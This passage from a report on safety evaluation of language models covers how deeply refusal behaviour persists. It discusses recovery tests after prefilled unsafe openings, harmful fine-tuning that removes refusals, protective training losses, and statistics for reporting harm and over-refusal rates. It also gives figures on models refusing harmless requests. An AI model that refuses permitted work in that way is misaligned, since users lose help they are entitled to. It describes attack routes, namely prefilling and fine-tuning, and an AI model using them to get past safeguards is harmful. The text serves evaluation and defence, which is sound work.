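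This is strong evidence that the model's refusals depended on its opening tokens, but if anything it suggests that the protected model lacks deep alignment. The loss left the model almost free to learn the later parts of the harmful answers, so the protected model could be as likely as the unprotected one to complete a harmful answer once it had begun. In the worked example, the loss preserves Model A's probability of 0.001 on the first token but does not lower the 0.9 that follows. A recovery test after the protected fine-tuning would show whether this is so.

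Deeper alignment doesn't guarantee durability either. After the same harmful fine-tuning without the protective loss, the recovery-trained Llama had an attack success rate of 55.2%, well below the original model's 88.9% but still far from safe. The relative reduction was much larger when the fine-tuning data were harmless. After fine-tuning on summaries, the recovery-trained model's rate was 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original. Evaluators should therefore report depth and durability separately.

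The protective loss can help a company that lets customers fine-tune its models, because the company controls the training. It does not protect open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can train them with a different loss.

### Protecting safety tokens at every position

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* constrains particular tokens instead of positions. It selects 50 tokens that an aligned Qwen2.5-7B makes more probable than its base model does when refusing. They include "cannot", but also ordinary tokens such as "I", "or" and the comma. Raising their scores throughout a reply cut the attack success rate in Qwen2.5-7B from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the scores of random tokens had almost no effect. Blocking the 50 tokens increased the attack success rate only to 41.5%. Raising these tokens' scores is therefore a powerful way to induce refusals, but the model can often reply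 safely without them.

During fine-tuning, the method keeps the model's probabilities for these tokens close to those of the aligned model at every position in the answer, and leaves other tokens mostly unconstrained. When the training answer is harmful, the aligned model may itself stop favouring refusal partway through, so the method mixes in a second set of probabilities, which the aligned model computes from the answer without the request. Across several models and tasks, with up to 10% harmful data, the paper reports attack success rates of 5.75–9.27% on StrongREJECT and 13.5–29.5% on HarmBench, with task accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

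The constraint covers every position, but it mainly preserves what the aligned model already does, so it may not make its alignment deeper. If that model rarely recovers after 100 harmful tokens, copying its probabilities there will mostly preserve the weakness. The probabilities computed without the request might improve recovery. Comparing recovery curves from before and after fine-tuning could test this.

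### A depth score from research on forgetting

Another measure of depth comes from research on how models lose old skills while learning new ones. In *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Wang (2025) scores each token position from 0 to 1 for how well the model remains aligned with a task. Depth is roughly the number of positions before the score falls below 0.7. Wang calls a depth of five or less shallow and recommends maintaining alignment over about 10 to 20 tokens. For Qwen2.5-3B after standard training, the scores at positions 1, 3, 5 and 10 were 0.85, 0.72, 0.58 and 0.42.

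The measured depth depends heavily on the threshold. If we interpolate linearly between those four scores, thresholds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 give depths of about 4.7, 3.3 and 1.8 tokens. Evaluators who use such a score should publish the values at each position so that others can apply a different threshold.

The scores also come from ordinary tasks, such as sorting messages by topic, and not from refusals. Wang's cut-offs therefore don't measure how many tokens of a harmful answer a model can recover from. Under those cut-offs, 20 tokens would count as deep, but recovery tests have found large failures after 100 or 500. An evaluator could adapt the idea by replacing the task score with the recovery rate at each position, then tracking how the resulting depth changes during fine-tuning.

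## Combining the measures in one evaluation report

Few evaluators can or need to run every test. The right tests depend on the evaluator's access to the model and on which failures could happen where people will use it.

### What each kind of access allows

The rows below run roughly from the least access to the most, although some interfaces return token probabilities without accepting prefilled replies.

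| Access | Measures it adds | What they can show | What they cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of replies | Whole-response harm, over-refusal, repeated samples, later turns, tool calls | How often the model helps with harm under the tested conditions | Whether it would stop after an unsafe opening |
| Prefilling | Recovery curves | How often it continues a stated set of unsafe openings | Why it stops, or how it handles other kinds of opening |
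| Token probabilities | First-token scores, and suppression if there is a reference model | How much training changed the probability of a given text | How harmful the model's own replies are |
| Weights | Full KL profiles, probes, tests of further training | What the hidden states contain, and how fast training removes refusals | How a product behaves with its own system prompt and filters |

Every report should include whole-response harm and over-refusal, because both can be measured from text alone and each is misleading without the other. It should also include a recovery curve if the interface allows prefilling. If it doesn't, the report should state that recovery was not tested, because readers may otherwise take a low harmful-response rate as evidence that safety alignment extends beyond the first few tokens.

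### An invented comparison

Take two invented models, C and D, tested on the same requests.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to harmful requests that open with a refusal | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful replies, judged in full | 1% | 2% |
| Harmful continuations after a 20-token unsafe opening | 56% | 4% |
| Harmless requests refused | 5% | 22% |

Models C and D would get equal scores if only their opening tokens were judged. Over full responses, C does slightly less harm and refuses far fewer harmless requests, but it usually continues an unsafe opening, which D almost never does. Neither model is better on every measure, so the choice depends on the deployment.

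Suppose a company wants a hosted chat service in which users can't prefill replies. Out of a million requests, 1,000 are harmful and another 20,000 are harmless but resemble harmful ones. C would give 10 harmful replies and refuse 1,000 harmless requests, while D would give 20 harmful replies and refuse 4,400 harmless ones. C is the better choice, provided the company doesn't let customers fine-tune it.

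If the developer plans to release the weights, anyone will be able to write the start of the reply, so C's 1% is weak evidence of what such a person could obtain. In that case D is much better than C, but it still isn't safe against repeated attempts or further training.

A combined score would hide all of this. Suppose the evaluator turns the last three rows into success rates, gives recovery a weight of $w$ and splits the rest equally between the other two. C scores $97 - 53w$ and D scores $88 + 8w$. At $w = 0.1$, C leads by 91.7 to 88.8. With equal weights for all three, D leads by 90.7 to 79.3. The ranking flips at a weight of about 15%, so the evaluator's choice of weight determines which model ranks first, and a reader who sees only the total can't tell that it did. *EvalSafetyGap* likewise recommends reporting capability, behavioural robustness and disclosure separately instead of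 merging them into a single safety score.

Similar choices arise with real models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results for the model as an agent without the production safeguards. Of all the models tested, it assisted with benign and dual-use security tasks most often and refused malicious requests least often.

### Zero failures and small differences

Suppose a model gives no harmful replies to 330 harmful requests. The 95% upper bound on its true rate is the rate $p$ at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

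$$(1 - p)^{330} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/330} \approx 0.009.$$

So the true rate could still be as high as about 0.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives almost the same answer. The 0.9% figure is a one-sided bound, and the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval would be 1.1%, so a report should state which it uses. The calculation assumes that the judge catches every harmful reply. If it catches only 90% of them, the bound rises to 1.0%.

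*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a result with no harmful replies shows at different sample sizes. A model with a true rate of 0.1% harmful replies would produce none on 520 prompts 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes almost 3,000 prompts, or about 30,000 if the true rate is 0.01%. Kaur does not dismiss benchmarks, since 299 prompts are enough to meet the same 5% standard when the true rate is around 1%.

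Comparing two models' harm rates takes more prompts than bounding the rate of one. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 4,670 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. By the same formula, detecting the difference between C's 1% and D's 2% takes about 2,300 prompts per model. The other differences in the table need far fewer, about 60 per model for over-refusal and under 20 for recovery. A test with 330 prompts of each kind would therefore probably show that D recovers better and that C over-refuses less, but probably not that C is safer in ordinary use.

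Those sample sizes are based on treating the two sets of results as unrelated. Giving both models the same prompts and comparing them prompt by prompt can reduce the number of prompts needed. Suppose C fails on 10 of 1,000 prompts and D fails on 20, including 8 on which C also fails.

| | D harmful | D safe |
|---|---|---|
| C harmful | 8 | 2 |
| C safe | 12 | 978 |

The difference is one percentage point. An analysis that ignores the pairing gives a 95% interval from −0.1 to 2.1 points, which includes zero. The paired analysis uses only the total number of prompts and the 14 on which the models disagree, and gives an interval from 0.3 to 1.7 points. An exact test is safer with counts this small, and it also indicates that chance is an unlikely explanation ($p$ = 0.013). If the models had failed on entirely different prompts, pairing would not have narrowed the interval.

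Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired analysis whenever two models answer the same questions, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, performs such comparisons. Such comparisons are still uncommon; *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

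### Repeated samples from the same prompt

If an evaluation samples ten replies to each of 330 prompts and none of the 3,300 replies is harmful, the formula above gives a bound of 0.09%, which is valid only if all the replies are independent. If the model either always or never fails on a given prompt, the bound is still 0.9%, the same as with one reply per prompt. Real models fall between these two cases.

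The usual correction is the design effect. With $m$ replies per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between replies to the same prompt, the replies are worth

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For 3,300 replies, ten per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, that is 600. Kaur warns against putting this number into the exact formula for zero failures, since it is only an approximation, and recommends a model that represents the correlation directly. A run with no failures can't reveal the correlation either, so the evaluator has to take it from another run or assume a cautious value.

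When there are enough failures, a simpler method is to average the replies to each prompt and treat the prompt as the unit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for this reason, and cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. Miller found a larger gap on one reading test, where several questions share each passage. The corrected standard error was three times the naive one. The same problem arises in a safety test with several rewordings, translations or unsafe openings for each request.

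Unclear units can make a published result hard to interpret. Kaur gives the example of the Claude 2 model card, in which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not report in the card how many of those were harmful. A reader can calculate the share of prompts with a flagged response, about 1.2%, but not the share of responses that were flagged, which is closer to what users would experience.

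Repeated samples reduce random variation, but with diminishing returns. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, four answers per question halve the variance. Even unlimited answers would remove only two thirds of it, and reducing the rest requires more questions.

Miller also suggests removing sampling noise by reading next-token probabilities. This works for a multiple-choice test where the first token is the whole answer, but in a refusal test it would score only the opening token. Miller also recommends against lowering the temperature just to make results more stable, because doing so changes the behaviour under test. This advice applies to safety evaluations too.

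Finally, the width of the interval depends on the claim. *New Report*, an introduction to statistical guidance by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes performance on a benchmark's own questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates for the wider population need a wider interval because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. Safety claims are nearly always about this wider population, since users will make requests outside the benchmark's 330. Even the wider interval covers only requests similar to those in the benchmark.

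### Worst categories

A model can have a low overall rate of harmful replies but a much higher rate in one category. For example, if 330 requests are split equally among 11 categories and a model gives three harmful replies, the overall rate is 0.9%. If all three are in the same category, the rate there is 10%.

The result for the worst category is also unreliable when categories are small. Zero failures in 30 prompts are still consistent with a true failure rate of 9.5%. If every category had a true rate of 1%, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one of the 11 showed two or more failures, an observed rate of at least 6.7%. An evaluator should therefore publish the counts for every category and retest the worst one on new prompts before concluding that the model is weak there.

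Ma and colleagues report their results in a format others could copy. They give a 95% interval and a sample size for each safety and over-refusal rate, and they point out the one figure that is based on 300 conversations instead of 537.

### What makes a result reproducible

Official guidance covers part of what a report needs. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI bodies from ten members including the UK, the US and the EU, published *Best Practice* for outside evaluators. It recommends recording the model version, provider, code version, prompt templates, sampling settings and scoring method, and stating whether safeguards were on. It also recommends giving uncertainty estimates and checking any judge model against human labels. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is a draft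 with similar aims.

But the network's document mainly concerns tests of capability. It explicitly excludes refusal testing, as well as evaluations of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. For measurements beyond the opening tokens, evaluators have to add several items themselves. A full record would include:

- the exact model version, who served it, and whether they had compressed the weights
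- the complete system prompt, and which separate safety filters were active
- the length limit, and how many replies reached it
- the temperature, other sampling settings, reasoning mode and number of samples per prompt
- the judge's version and instructions, the text it received, and its agreement with people on these replies
- the source and length of the unsafe openings, and whether the tested model wrote them, since some models can detect inserted text
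- whether training included the test prompts, similar refusals or recovery examples
- the number of prompts and of harmful replies in each category.

The network warns in its guidance that providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, and that outputs can vary even at temperature zero. Separate filters can also replace the model's reply. When Claude Fable 5 declined a task, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis included those answers in its scores, while another, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included them and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

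The item on training is the hardest for an outsider to fill in, because often only the developer knows the answer. If the developer hasn't disclosed it, the report should list it as "unknown".

Two sentences can give most of this information for a single result. For the invented Model D, they might read: "With no system prompt, at temperature 1 and with a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model gave harmful continuations to 13 of 330 requests (3.9%, 95% interval 2.3–6.6%) after 20-token openings written by another model. Its training included recovery examples of up to 100 tokens."

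### What a recent system card reports

Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result reported with both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact total.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, states that the tests used the final version of the model, with thinking enabled and without the production safeguards. It reports harm and over-refusal across the same 16 policy areas and seven languages, with a margin of error for most figures. It gives each result both without a system prompt and with a near-final version of the prompt used on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. The harmful rates below are 100% minus the card's harmless rates.

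| | Harmful, no system prompt | Harmful, claude.ai | Over-refusal, no system prompt | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |

Opus 5 gave fewer harmful replies than Fable 5.1 without a system prompt, but more on claude.ai. A report that didn't say which system prompt was used, if any, could have ranked either model as safer.

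Without a system prompt, most of the gap between the two models came from requests about illegal substances, according to the card. On these, Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details, so an opening-token score would have missed many of these replies. Anthropic describes its grading as deliberately conservative, and many of the flagged replies discouraged drug use, so 5.33% probably overstates the rate of serious failures.

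Separating results by topic and by type of test also shows differences that an average can hide. On child safety, Fable 5.1 without a system prompt gave harmless replies to 99.90% of single harmful requests but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% (± 6%) of longer conversations. The two tests use different criteria, so conversation length may not explain the whole gap.

The account of the single-turn tests also omits the number of prompts, the length limit, the sampling settings and the judge, and refers readers to the Opus 5 card for the method. It gives a margin of ± 0.73 points for Fable 5.1's harmless rate and ± 0.16 for Opus 5's, without explaining the difference. It gives no margin for the 0% over-refusal rate, and readers can't calculate an upper bound without the number of prompts.

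The card's section on harmful requests also has no recovery curve. Outsiders can't prefill recent Claude models, so Anthropic would have to run that test itself or give an outside evaluator prefill access.
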